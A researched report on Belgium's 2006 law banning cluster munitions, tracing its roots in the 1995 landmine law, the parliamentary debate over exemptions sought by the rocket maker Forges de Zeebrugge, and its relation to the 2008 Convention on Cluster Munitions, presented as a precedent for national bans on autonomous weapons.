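# Belgium's 2006 cluster munition ban as a precedent for national bans on autonomous weapons

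## Cluster munitions, national bans and Belgium's earlier landmine law

In 2006 Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions by law, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. An international treaty banning them, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, followed in 2008. Campaigners and Belgian legislators have since cited this sequence as a reason not to wait for a treaty before passing national bans on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Belgium had also banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before the treaty banning them, and the expectation that a Belgian ban leads to a treaty comes from that earlier case.

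### How cluster munitions work and fail

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in flight and scatters smaller explosive munitions, called submunitions, over an area. A fuze opens the container after a delay or at a certain height, and often a small charge pushes the submunitions out. Fins, a ribbon or a small parachute turns each submunition nose down as it falls, and spin and air drag arm it. It should then explode when it hits something hard. In many current submunitions, the metal casing breaks into fragments that wound people, and a copper-lined charge forms a jet that pierces armour, according to *Guide sur les armes à sous-munitions* (2010), a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD).

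Armies value cluster munitions because one strike can cover infantry, vehicles or an artillery battery whose exact position the gunners do not know, and firing fewer times exposes the gunners to less return fire. But most submunitions fall unguided and can hit anything in the area they cover. A single Yugoslav Orkan rocket scatters 288 submunitions over about 20,000 square metres. In May 1995, Orkan rockets hit Zagreb, killing 7 civilians and injuring 196. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found that the launcher, fired from close to its maximum range, could not hit specific targets.

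Cluster munitions also cause harm after an attack, because some submunitions do not explode on impact. They can fail because of faulty assembly, age, release at the wrong height or speed, soft ground or collisions in the air. In southern Lebanon in 2006, many fell through citrus, banana and olive trees, which slowed them so much that the striker did not hit the detonator hard enough to set it off. A submunition that has failed in this way may explode at the slightest movement.

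Published estimates of the failure rate range from about 2 percent to more than 40 percent. Manufacturers' figures are usually well below what clearance teams find, mainly because tests differ from combat. GICHD cites estimates of 30 percent for the American submunitions dropped on Laos and at least 9.6 percent for British cluster bombs in the Falklands in 1982.

Even a low failure rate leaves many unexploded submunitions because each salvo releases so many. One salvo of 12 rockets from a multiple-launch system releases 7,728 submunitions. If 2 percent fail, about 155 remain on the ground. About 742 would remain at the Falklands rate, and about 2,318 at the Laos rate of 30 percent. Those two rates come from other weapons, so they illustrate scale and do not measure that rocket's reliability. In Laos itself, a 30 percent failure rate among 260 million submunitions gives 78 million unexploded.

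Better fuzes reduce the number of unexploded submunitions but do not eliminate them. Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct mechanism, failed much less often in Lebanon than older types did, but more often than its makers had advertised.

### What a national ban can reach

Parliaments and governments have four instruments against a weapon like this, and they differ in whom they bind:

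- A statute is a law that a parliament passes. Courts enforce it, a breach can be a crime, and undoing it takes new legislation.
- A moratorium is a government's decision to suspend use, production or trade, which the government can lift without new legislation. Belgium began one on mine exports in June 1993.
- A resolution asks a government to act. It creates no offence and binds no court. In December 1992 the European Parliament passed one that called for a five-year European moratorium on mine exports.
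- A treaty binds the states that consent to it, for as long as they stay in. The defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia announced on 18 March 2025 that they wanted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 agreement prohibiting anti-personnel mines, as Handicap International's *Mines antipersonnel* (2026) recounts.

A national ban is a statute by which one state prohibits a weapon within its own jurisdiction. It can cover that state's forces and stocks and the companies that make or trade the weapon there. It can also extend to banks and funds that invest in the manufacturers. It cannot restrict other states' arsenals or recall weapons that have already left the country.

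PRB, the main Belgian landmine producer, went bankrupt in 1989, so Belgium's later ban on manufacture did not close any working PRB factory. Belgian law also could not affect the PRB mines already abroad. *Europe/Central Asia*, a 1999 country-by-country survey by Human Rights Watch, reports that they had been found in Angola, Iraq, Namibia, Rwanda, Somalia and Zambia, among other places.

Of the four, only a treaty can work for other states' arsenals, and the usual forum for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 UN framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines or blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. A state that wants to keep a weapon can therefore block a ban on its own. The other members must then settle for what the most reluctant member will accept, or negotiate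 elsewhere.

At a CCW review conference in November 2006, twenty-five states called for negotiations on a new cluster munitions treaty, but several major military powers opposed the idea. The supporters went outside the CCW and began what became the Oslo Process. There is a good reason for the CCW's consensus rule, since a treaty that the largest military powers reject doesn't limit the largest arsenals, but the rule also lets those powers block negotiations from starting.

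### Belgium's landmine law

On 10 March 1994 a group of Belgian senators introduced a bill against anti-personnel mines. Lallemand and Dardenne (1994) wrote in *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel et pièges* that mines struck fighters and civilians without distinction and continued to do so after the fighting ended. The bill followed a year of public campaigning by the Belgian branch of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

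The landmine bill amended Belgium's weapons law of 3 January 1933, which had a short list of prohibited weapons such as daggers, sword-sticks and coshes. The bill added mines, booby traps and similar devices to the list. Under the 1933 law, nobody could then make, repair, sell, import, transport, store or carry them.

A separate provision covered the army and other public authorities. The text that the Senate sent to the lower house, printed as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995), barred them from using, acquiring or supplying mines for five years. The government could renew the ban by royal decree, and an exception let the army keep training its mine-clearance specialists.

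The Chamber justice committee's report, *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (Coveliers, 1995), records three objections to the landmine bill from the defence ministry's representative: the safety of Belgian soldiers, solidarity within NATO, and the fact that a Belgian law would solve nothing in Cambodia. The last was plainly true, but supporters already believed that a national ban could help produce an international one. One member, Beaufays, hoped that Belgium's lead would let it press other countries to follow, for instance at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, in late March, or at the CCW review conference due later that year.

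Coveliers also raised the point that a minister who broke the ban might face prosecution, because the ban was part of the 1933 law and that law's general criminal penalties applied to it. The justice minister promised a note on the question, but it had not arrived when the committee finished its report. The committee still approved the bill unanimously, and the Chamber passed it on 2 March 1995.

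The defence ministry's representative called the five-year clause a "moratorium" with some reason, because the prohibition on the army would lapse after five years unless the cabinet renewed it. The prohibition was statutory, so only parliament could undo it before then.

The Act also did not expressly forbid the army to store mines. Legislators had assumed that the army would get rid of nearly all of its stock, then learned that it meant to keep 120,000 mines for training. A second bill was introduced to close this gap. *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933* (Cuyt, 1996) records the committee debate on that bill, which is the best evidence of how the first law looked a year later. The defence minister conceded that most countries had not followed Belgium's example. One member, Mairesse, thought it dangerous to remain an eternal pioneer while the rest of the world stood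 still, and wanted to wait to see how other governments reacted.

The minister also said the government had cited the law in UN and NATO operations to resist rules of engagement that would have allowed Belgian troops to lay mines, an effect that nobody had advertised. A national ban can therefore give a government a reason to refuse such rules when its troops serve alongside allies, even though it cannot disarm those allies.

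The committee settled on a three-year deadline for destroying the stock, and the second Act passed. Belgium finished early, having destroyed 433,441 mines by late 1997, according to Human Rights Watch. That was about 93,000 more than the total the defence ministry had given the Chamber in 1995.

Belgium banned mines in 1995 and completed the ban in 1996. The Act of 9 March 1995 made mines a prohibited weapon and barred the army from using them, and the Act of 24 June 1996 added a ban on state stockpiles and a duty to destroy them. Belgium's ambassador to the UN, Reyn (1996), cited both Acts by those dates in *Lettre datée du 17 octobre 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général*. Official sources disagree on the year of the ban. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Approche belge dans la lutte contre les mines* (2024) gives 1996, while the ministry's web page on conventional weapons gives 1995.

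Accounts of Belgium's landmine law usually omit a third date, 2000, when parliament removed the five-year limit on the army's prohibition on a proposal by Senator Mahoux (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Wetsontwerp betreffende het definitieve verbod op antipersoonsmijnen*, 2000). The permanent domestic ban on the army's use of mines therefore came a year after the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force.

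### Belgium's part in the Mine Ban Treaty

In July 1995, four months after the first Act, Foreign Minister Erik Derycke chaired an international meeting on mine clearance in Geneva and suggested it was time to consider a convention banning mines. The CCW review conference opened in Vienna that September and made little progress. It closed in Geneva in May 1996 with new restrictions on mines but no ban.

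At the close of that conference, the head of the Belgian delegation said his country was ready to spend several years on a ban, preferably through the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva. He added that "this would not be done tomorrow". The treaty was negotiated outside that body and opened for signature nineteen months later. Canada had invited governments to Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged them to return with a finished treaty in little more than a year. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo.

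Belgium belonged to the core group of governments that drove that process, and from 24 to 27 June 1997 it hosted the conference that moved it from political campaigning to negotiation. More than 150 states took part. The organisers had decided that 45 signatures on the closing declaration would make it credible, and 97 states signed, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997) shows. In the declaration, the signatories forwarded Austria's draft to the Oslo negotiations and set the end of 1997 as the target for signing the treaty. In Oslo, Belgium initiated Article 18, which lets a state apply the main obligations before the treaty enters into force.

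The best argument that the 1995 statute helped to bring this about is that it gave Belgium credibility. Human Rights Watch explicitly argues that Austria, whose own ban took effect on 1 January 1997, had the standing to draft the text and host a meeting on it because it had already prohibited mines. The same reasoning plausibly applies to Belgium as host in Brussels. Human Rights Watch is a sympathetic source, since both governments helped to fund the survey, but its argument makes sense because a government that has given up a weapon can ask others to do so without being accused of hypocrisy.

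The argument that the law set the treaty in motion is much weaker. International pressure preceded the law. The European Parliament passed its resolution in 1992, and France called for a CCW review conference in February 1993. According to its own defence minister, Belgium still had few followers in March 1996. Canada changed that the same year by deciding to work outside the CCW and set a deadline. The law made Belgium a stronger participant in a process that others started, and it probably would have mattered far less without Canada's decision.

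None of the mine laws dealt with cluster munitions as such. The 1995 definition covered any device on, under or near a surface, "designed or adapted" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact. Beaufays told the committee that this covered submunitions. A justice committee report quoted by Human Rights Watch was narrower, and mentioned submunitions deliberately set not to explode on first contact, so that they would act like mines. A submunition that merely fails to explode does not fit that description, because nobody designed it to be set off by a person. Ordinary cluster munitions, which leave such duds behind, were still legal in Belgium.

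## How Belgium passed its cluster munition ban and what it prohibited

Senator Philippe Mahoux, who had made the army's landmine ban permanent in 2000, proposed a bill against cluster munitions in the Senate's 2004–2005 session. As the landmine law had done with mines, the bill added submunitions to the list of prohibited weapons in the law of 3 January 1933. The Senate passed it unanimously on 7 July 2005, and the Chamber passed the same text on 16 February 2006. The same day, four members signed a second bill that narrowed the ban. The Weapons Act of 8 June 2006, which replaced the 1933 law, included both the ban and its exemptions.

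### The bill's passage

The Senate's five-article text, printed as the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (2005), defined submunitions and added them to the list of prohibited weapons. The 1933 law let the government authorise the manufacture of some prohibited weapons for sale abroad, but the bill ruled this out for submunitions, as earlier legislation had for mines. It also applied the rules on the state's own mines to submunitions, including the time limit for destroying stocks, which would start when the law was published.

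The Chamber's defence committee debated the bill between November 2005 and February 2006. Van der Maelen (2006), one of the bill's main supporters, reported the discussions in *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*. He wanted Belgium to ban the weapon first and then work for a treaty, as he believed it had done with mines, though this overstated Belgium's part in the Mine Ban Treaty. He cared so much about the exact wording because he expected Belgian diplomats to argue from it abroad.

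Paul Huynen, who headed the Foreign Ministry's disarmament section, gave the committee little reason to expect a quick treaty. At a hearing on 19 December 2005, he said that CCW members had just failed, after four years of talks, even to open negotiations on restricting anti-vehicle mines. Russia and China had objected, and he expected them to use the same arguments against restricting cluster munitions. Only about 30 of the CCW's 100 members had answered a questionnaire on how humanitarian law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants. A separate debate on cluster munitions was possible in theory from 2007. Huynen said the ministry would gladly take the lead again if the chances of success were as good as they had been for mines.

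Some sources date the ban to 16 February 2006, when the Chamber's vote finished parliament's work on Mahoux's bill. The text still needed royal assent and publication, so it did not yet bind anyone. Other sources give June 2006, the date of the Weapons Act. June is the better date for when the ban became enforceable law, and February for when Belgium's parliament committed itself. Both dates fall before the Oslo Process began.

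### Forges de Zeebrugge and the argument about jobs

Unlike the landmine ban, the cluster munition ban put a Belgian company's order at risk. Forges de Zeebrugge (FZ), a rocket maker in Herstal, near Liège, owned by the French group Thales, was developing a 70-millimetre rocket with eight submunitions for Germany's Tiger attack helicopters. Jean-Claude Lacroix, director of the trade association Belgian Security and Defence Industry, put its case to the committee.

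The rocket he described was very different from the older cluster bombs that had caused most of the casualties under discussion. A timed fuze opens the warhead directly above the target, so the submunitions fall vertically. FZ calculated that at a range of 6 kilometres this cut the spread in range from about 1.2 kilometres with a standard warhead to 25 metres. Lacroix said test firings had confirmed the calculation. Each submunition has an impact fuze and an independent backup that detonates it 35 seconds after release on any kind of ground. Germany would not start production without assurance that 99 percent of the submunitions would work.

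Lacroix said the German programme represented 40 percent of FZ's turnover for at least four years. He also argued that a customer that could not get the submunition warhead from FZ would buy everything elsewhere, because armies prefer to buy a whole range of ammunition from one supplier, since the rockets, launchers and sights have to work together. By that reasoning, the ban put at risk the whole German Tiger programme, which he put at 70 percent of turnover and about 150 jobs. He added that a neighbouring country would take over the production at once and civilians would be no safer.

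Luc Mampaey of GRIP, a Brussels research group on peace and security, disputed the economic argument. Van der Maelen told the committee that, according to GRIP, FZ was not in financial difficulty and only a handful of its 50 or so employees worked on the project. Van der Maelen himself thought Thales was unlikely to move the company's operations over a limited part of its business. Lacroix replied that GRIP usually worked from press releases without knowing the real situation. Talbia Belhouari, a socialist member, answered that GRIP's figures came partly from the National Bank.

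Lacroix's figures support GRIP on employment. He said the programme meant 10,000 hours of work at FZ and at least 8,000 at its main subcontractors. At about 1,700 hours a year for a full-time worker, 18,000 hours is about eleven jobs, or fewer if the figure covers several years. The 250 jobs he also cited included everyone who depended on FZ directly or indirectly, whatever they made. His turnover figure is harder to dismiss, since losing 40 percent of sales would hurt a company of 55 people even if few of them worked on the product. The larger losses he described would happen only if Germany dropped FZ altogether. He based that prediction on general purchasing practice and cited no statement from the customer.

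### The attempt to spare submunitions that destroy themselves

The industry asked the committee for an exemption rather than a rejection of the bill. Lacroix proposed exempting munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if the submunitions were guided and had a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism that worked 99 percent of the time. A self-destruct mechanism blows up a submunition that has failed to explode on impact, while a self-neutralising one makes it harmless. He took the number ten from the rules of a Norwegian government investment fund, and said the limit would exempt only 5 of the 150 types on a list compiled by Handicap International.

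Members tabled three versions of this exemption, which differed more than their sponsors' speeches suggested. On 24 January, Monfils (2006), in *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, proposed prohibiting munitions that lacked such a mechanism and held more than ten submunitions. As worded, the ban applied only to munitions that met both conditions, so it would have allowed a shell with hundreds of self-destructing submunitions or one with nine that had no safety mechanism.

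On 1 February, Meeus and Goris (2006) proposed in *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* to prohibit only explosive submunitions without a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, and set no limit on how many submunitions a munition could hold. On the same day, Monfils and his colleague Robert Denis corrected the January wording so that a munition would be exempt only if it held at most ten submunitions and all of them had such a mechanism.

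These details determined whether the ban would cover Israel's M85 submunition, which Britain bought in artillery shells that held 49 each. The January amendment and the one from Meeus and Goris would both have left those shells legal because the M85 has a self-destruct mechanism. The corrected version would have prohibited them. FZ's rocket, with eight submunitions, would have been legal under all three.

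Monfils reasoned that the law's purpose was to protect civilians from unexploded submunitions, so it should not cover a design that removed that danger. He also worried that a manufacturer could escape the ban by arguing that a submunition is ammunition and therefore not a "prohibited weapon". To prevent this, his amendments moved the ban to the part of the 1933 law that deals with ammunition.

Kevin Bryant, a bomb disposal specialist at Handicap International who had spent 24 years in the British army, doubted that any design removed the danger. Manufacturers got their 99 percent figure from tests, and a submunition that hits the ground at speed without exploding is probably damaged, along with its self-destruct mechanism. If that mechanism also fails, anyone who picks up the submunition faces two fuzes that might still work. Bryant said that two Israeli experts had died clearing unexploded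 M85s after tests. British forces fired about 98,000 M85s around Basra in 2003, and he estimated that at least 2,000 remained unexploded.

He and Van der Maelen also thought a limit of ten per rocket would achieve little, because an army could fire more rockets. Lacroix replied that advanced munitions cost more, and he accepted that rich and poor armies would use different kinds. Van der Maelen saw that as a reason to refuse the exemption. He recalled that during the landmine negotiations, developed countries had proposed allowing mines that destroyed themselves, and poorer countries had refused a ban that applied only to those who could not afford the expensive kind. He argued that Belgium could not ask for a total ban abroad while exempting its own high-technology product at home.

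This was the strongest argument against the amendments for anyone who wanted a treaty, but it depended on other states being willing to listen. Ingrid Meeus predicted that a very strict law would isolate Belgium and that other states would follow a more gradual one. Stef Goris warned that the ban would take one of the most reliable products off the market and that armies would buy cheaper Russian and Chinese ones instead. Monfils pointed to Belgium's law on universal jurisdiction, which had let Belgian courts try certain grave crimes wherever they occurred. Its supporters had also promised that other states would follow, but he said that none did and that Belgium later had to cut the law back.

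All the amendments failed. Monfils and two party colleagues tabled the corrected exemption again on 2 February, after the committee had finished, but it failed again. The final version, the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (2006), is little more than a note that the text is identical to the Senate's.

Members had a procedural reason to vote against changes that some of them supported, because an amended bill would have gone back to the Senate. Monfils explained in March that most members had wanted to avoid this and had chosen to pass the bill as it stood and correct it separately.

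### What the definition covered before and after the second bill

The second bill's sponsors signed it on 16 February 2006, though it is often dated to March, when the committee debated it. The sponsors came from the four parties of the governing coalition and included both Goris and Van der Maelen. Giet, Bacquelaine and colleagues (2006), in *Proposition de loi précisant la loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier*, presented it as a clarification. The earlier text, also from February, defined a submunition as any munition that separates from a parent munition to perform its function. It added that this covers munitions or explosive charges designed to explode at some point after their release. The second bill kept both sentences of the definition and listed devices that do not count as submunitions.

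| Device | Text passed on 16 February 2006 | Definition with the second bill's exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cluster bomb | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Smoke dispenser | Unclear | Permitted if it contains only smoke material |
| Guided anti-armour munition with several explosive submunitions | Prohibited | Permitted if it meets every condition of the exemption |

Both versions of the law ban ordinary cluster bombs. The bomblets separate from the container and are meant to explode, and no exemption allows the way they scatter over an area. Neither version contains a reliability threshold, so even a bomb that left no duds would be illegal.

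Whether the February definition covered smoke dispensers depends on which of its sentences carries more weight. The army's representative feared that the ban covered smoke and illuminating rounds, since these also release several objects from one container. Bryant read the second sentence as limiting the definition to things that explode, which would exclude smoke canisters. His reading seems the better one, and Van der Maelen shared his conclusion, but a soldier or supplier facing prosecution would have had to rely on it in court. The second bill settled the question for smoke and lighting equipment, and for devices designed solely as electrical or electronic countermeasures.

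The anti-armour exemption was a real change. A carrier that releases several explosive charges over a column of tanks fits both sentences of the February definition. Under the second bill it is legal if it meets four conditions, all of which Van der Maelen said must apply together:

- Its munitions serve only to pierce and destroy armoured vehicles.
- It cannot saturate a combat zone indiscriminately, and users must be able to control where it goes.
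- Its munitions, if they explode at all, can do so only on impact.
- They can never explode because a person touches them, comes near them or is present.

The committee report from the Chambre des représentants de Belgique (2006) shows that members were unsure what the exemption would permit. Joseph Arens noted that the sponsors' commentary did not require guidance for each munition, only enough control over the carrier and its opening mechanism to prevent random scattering. Thierry Giet replied that the law's wording counted, not the commentary. Luc Sevenhans objected that the exemption covered carriers with several munitions, while the definition of a submunition could also cover a carrier with just one. Goris said a single munition did not amount to a cluster. His view makes sense as policy, but the February definition does not specify a number of munitions, so read literally, it still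 bans a carrier with one munition, even though that looks safer than a carrier with several.

Denis worried that a charge able to pierce a tank can also kill soldiers standing beside it. A judge has to read a criminal provision strictly, so the word "only" might leave the exemption with nothing to cover. He wanted to insert "normally". The committee rejected this by 10 votes to 4, then approved the bill by 12 votes with 2 abstentions.

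Goris told members that the second bill would ease concerns at FZ and at the port of Antwerp, which feared a ban on transit. The bill helped the port only with the exempted devices, because transporting ordinary cluster munitions remained an offence. Lacroix's own description of the rocket makes it doubtful that the bill helped FZ. He had said that FZ made weapons to put enemy troops out of action, which does not fit a rule limited to armour. The backup fuze, which the industry had offered as its main safeguard, also conflicted with the exemption, because it would detonate a submunition 35 seconds after release and the exemption allows an explosion only on impact. Giet said it was up to manufacturers to build something that met the conditions.

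The second bill was much narrower than the failed amendments. It legalised some weapons that the February text had prohibited, based on their purpose and effect. A self-destruct mechanism did not exempt a submunition meant for use against people.

### Penalties, investment and the destruction of stocks

Nobody may make, repair, display for sale, sell, distribute, import, transport, store or carry a prohibited weapon in Belgium. The Weapons Act took this list of banned activities from the 1933 law. Article 23 of the Act sets a prison sentence of one month to five years, a fine of €100 to €25,000, or both. The 1933 law, as Giet and colleagues reprinted it, also required the authorities to seize, confiscate and destroy the weapons, even if they did not belong to the person convicted. Separate provisions covered the state.

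Parliament extended the ban through the law of 20 March 2007, which prohibited the financing of companies, Belgian or foreign, that make anti-personnel mines or submunitions. Bryant had told the committee that the European Parliament wanted such a ban and that Norway had already excluded cluster munition makers from its petroleum fund. The law reached further than the ban on manufacture in one respect, because a Belgian bank could break it by lending to a foreign manufacturer of these weapons. It exempted funds that track a stock or bond index.

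The state also had three years, until June 2009, to destroy its stocks. It missed that deadline and finished in 2010, though it had destroyed its mines early. It destroyed 115,210 munitions containing 10.1 million submunitions, about 88 in each. If an army had fired them all, roughly 500,000 to 3 million submunitions would have failed to explode, based on the failure rates of 5 to 30 percent that Mahoux cited.

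Belgium gave up little military capability under the ban. It had produced and stockpiled cluster munitions, but its forces are not known to have used them. The army's representative told the committee in December 2005 that the army had had no cluster bombs for some years. Its remaining submunitions were in artillery shells without self-destruct mechanisms, and the army was about to retire the weapon system that fired them. He said the retirement was due to a reorganisation of the armed forces, not the bill, and that the defence ministry was already looking into a contract to dispose of the shells.

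The law mostly took away future options. Belgium could no longer sell the surplus shells to another army or buy modern replacements unless parliament changed the law. The effect on industry was more immediate, though uncertain. Lacroix said that neither FZ nor Mecar, another Belgian ammunition maker, had ever manufactured a cluster bomb, and that FZ's earlier submunition rocket from the 1980s had stopped at the prototype stage. FZ therefore stood to lose a product it had nearly finished developing and any other orders that depended on it.

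## From the Belgian law to the 2008 treaty, and the treaty since

When the Weapons Act took effect in June 2006, no negotiations on a cluster munition treaty were under way. Thirty months later, 94 states signed a treaty in Oslo. In between, a war in Lebanon, a failed conference in Geneva and a decision by Norway probably each did more to bring the treaty about than the Belgian law did. The Dutch peace organisation PAX has since written that Belgium's national laws on mines and cluster munitions "played a crucial role" in the treaty negotiations, and both laws did precede the treaties.

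### From Brussels to Dublin

The bill that the Belgian Senate passed in July 2005 went further than the main international campaign did at the time. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which non-governmental organisations had launched in November 2003, was not yet asking for a ban, only for states to stop using the weapon until they had resolved its humanitarian problems. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls 2004 and 2005 the coalition's "wilderness years". Some experienced members, including Human Rights Watch and the British group Landmine Action, thought it too early to demand a ban.

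Norway's defence ministry decided in May 2006 to suspend the use of cluster munitions while it tested how often they failed. The UN estimated that Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon that July and August, and that up to a million failed to explode, though it later lowered the second figure to hundreds of thousands. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009), the fullest country-by-country record of the negotiations, describes the war in Lebanon as the catalyst for diplomatic action.

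At the CCW review conference that November, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions, and 26 states supported them. The conference, which worked by consensus, rejected the proposal, with the United States and Russia among its strongest opponents. On the last day, 17 November, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the CCW.

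Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them, all but Japan, Poland and Romania, agreed to conclude a treaty by 2008. Their declaration covered cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that deliberately left open whether the treaty would ban all cluster munitions or only some.

That question dominated the next three conferences, in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. A loose group of about fourteen governments, including Britain, France and Germany, wanted exemptions for some types of submunition, a transition period in which states could still use banned types, and protection for troops serving alongside allies outside the treaty. At Vienna in December 2007, Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research institute and the consultancy Colin King Associates presented a study of the M85, the self-destructing submunition that several of these governments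 hoped to keep. The study's test and combat data refuted the claim that the M85 worked 99 percent of the time. Kevin Bryant had argued much the same to the Belgian committee two years earlier, with less data.

The rules for the final negotiations in Dublin also favoured a broad ban. Any state that wanted to change the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. The conference never voted, but governments seeking exemptions knew they could be outvoted.

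On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It has no general exemption for submunitions that self-destruct or meet a reliability standard, and no transition period. But the governments worried about their alliances got Article 21, which allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. The treaty opened for signature on 3 December 2008 and entered into force on 1 August 2010.

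### Which states acted before the treaty

Several governments acted on their own before Dublin, but few of them did what Belgium had done:

- **Statutes:** Austria was the only other state to pass a national ban before the treaty existed. The two chambers of its parliament approved it on 6 and 20 December 2007, and it took effect on 8 January 2008.
- **Moratoriums:** Norway began one in 2006 and extended it that November until a treaty was in place. Austria and the Netherlands followed in 2007, and Croatia announced one that December. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Bulgaria did so in February 2008.
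- **Pledges:** Hungary announced in May 2007 that it would enact a moratorium. The 46 states that endorsed the Oslo declaration promised to conclude a treaty but did not have to give up any weapon in the meantime.

Spain's moratorium of June 2008 and Ireland's statute of 2 December 2008 came after the Dublin conference. The Irish law implemented the treaty, so Ireland did not act first.

Before the Dublin conference, six states had moratoriums and two had statutes. At the Oslo conference, Belgium had urged other states to pass national measures as a "first layer of action", but most of those that acted followed Norway in choosing a moratorium, which is easier to undo than a statute.

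### How the Belgian law could have helped

The Belgian law could have influenced the treaty by setting an example, giving Belgian diplomats credibility, pressuring manufacturers or supplying a definition.

There is good evidence that politicians abroad noticed the example. In *Question écrite n° 79531*, a written question to the French foreign minister in November 2005, Blum (2005) called the Belgian Senate's vote a decisive first step and asked for the minister's position. In *Question écrite n° 104451*, in September 2006, Taubira cited the Belgian law and the Norwegian moratorium as signs that the international campaign was starting to work. Blum sat with the governing conservatives and Taubira with the opposition Socialists, so the example had some appeal across party lines.

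The Belgian law did not change the French government's position. The defence ministry told Taubira in October 2006 that cluster munitions were legal and that French forces could not do without them. Asensi raised the matter again in December in *Question écrite n° 114804*, citing the Lebanon war instead of the Belgian law. The reply, published three weeks before the Oslo conference, again rejected a complete ban. France changed its position only shortly before or during the Dublin negotiations.

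Belgium's influence on Norway is harder to judge. Norway's moratorium followed the Belgian vote by about three months, and the vote may well have encouraged it. But Norway had already decided in 2003 not to use cluster munitions in Afghanistan, and it tied the 2006 moratorium to its own tests. An Austrian charity for mine victims had pressed its country's parliament to examine the issue, and in July 2006 parliament passed a resolution asking the government to support a treaty. The foreign minister announced Austria's ban at the opening of the Vienna conference, so by then the treaty talks were probably a stronger influence than Belgium.

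*Small States and New Norms of Warfare* (Petrova 2007) makes a stronger case for Belgian influence. It argues that Belgium and Norway both played leading but different roles, and that domestic action prepared the ground for international rules. This is plausible for the period before the Oslo Process, but the paper was published in 2007, so it cannot show what mattered in Dublin the following year.

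The evidence on credibility is weaker than it was for landmines. Belgium had belonged to the core group that led the mine negotiations, but it did not join the Oslo Process core group of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and later the Holy See. None of these had a statute banning cluster munitions when the process began. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action report that the Belgian government and military were at first reluctant to embrace the process fully. At the CCW in November 2006, Belgium signed a declaration calling for a ban on unreliable or inaccurate cluster munitions and on any use among concentrations of civilians, which was much less than its own law required. Van der Maelen had wanted a strict law so that Belgian diplomats could argue from it, but at this point they were not doing so.

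Belgium later drew on its experience. In October 2007 it hosted a European conference on destroying stocks and helping victims. In Dublin it cited its missions with NATO, the EU and the UN as evidence that a state with a ban could still work with allies that had none. This evidence was useful because Belgium had had a ban for two years, but other governments still insisted on Article 21. Belgium also cited its own stockpile destruction as proof that stocks could be destroyed quickly, but it later missed its deadline.

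Belgium's most visible contribution to the treaty process came from a charity, the Belgian branch of Handicap International. It organised the Ban Advocates, a group of cluster munition survivors who lobbied delegates throughout the process. The same branch had asked the Belgian Senate for a ban in 2005, so the law and this later lobbying partly share a cause.

The law affected one producer, Forges de Zeebrugge, which stopped making its submunition rocket after the ban. The loss of this one product probably did not change any government's position on the treaty. The 2007 ban on financing manufacturers may have influenced Luxembourg, which included a similar prohibition in its draft law of December 2008. The treaty does not make clear whether states must forbid such investment.

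### The treaty's definition and the Belgian one

If Belgium had supplied the treaty's legal wording, the two texts should resemble each other. They do so only in part. The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from this definition only if it meets five conditions together:

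- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable if it fails to explode, for instance because its battery runs out.

The negotiators wanted to exempt from the ban only weapons that would neither scatter explosives over an area nor leave dangerous duds. Austria opposed the exemption in Dublin. In 2009, Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action knew of three weapons that qualified: the American SADARM, the Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155. The last two release two submunitions each.

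Belgium's anti-armour exemption starts from purpose and effect instead. It sets no maximum number, no minimum weight and no requirement for electronics.

A weapon can therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, a guided carrier that releases twelve 5-kilogram submunitions, which can attack only tanks and explode only on impact, could qualify for the Belgian exemption, but the treaty prohibits it because it has too many submunitions. The treaty permits the SMArt 155, whose submunitions search for a vehicle as they descend, fire at it from above and destroy themselves if they find none. The Belgian exemption, read literally, does not cover it, because the exemption allows explosions only on impact and these submunitions explode in the air.

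The treaty's exclusion is closer to the exemption that Belgium's arms industry had unsuccessfully requested, including the limit of fewer than ten submunitions. But its weight requirement makes it much stricter. Eight submunitions of more than 4 kilograms each would weigh over 32 kilograms, far more than an entire 70-millimetre rocket, so the treaty would also have prohibited the Forges de Zeebrugge product.

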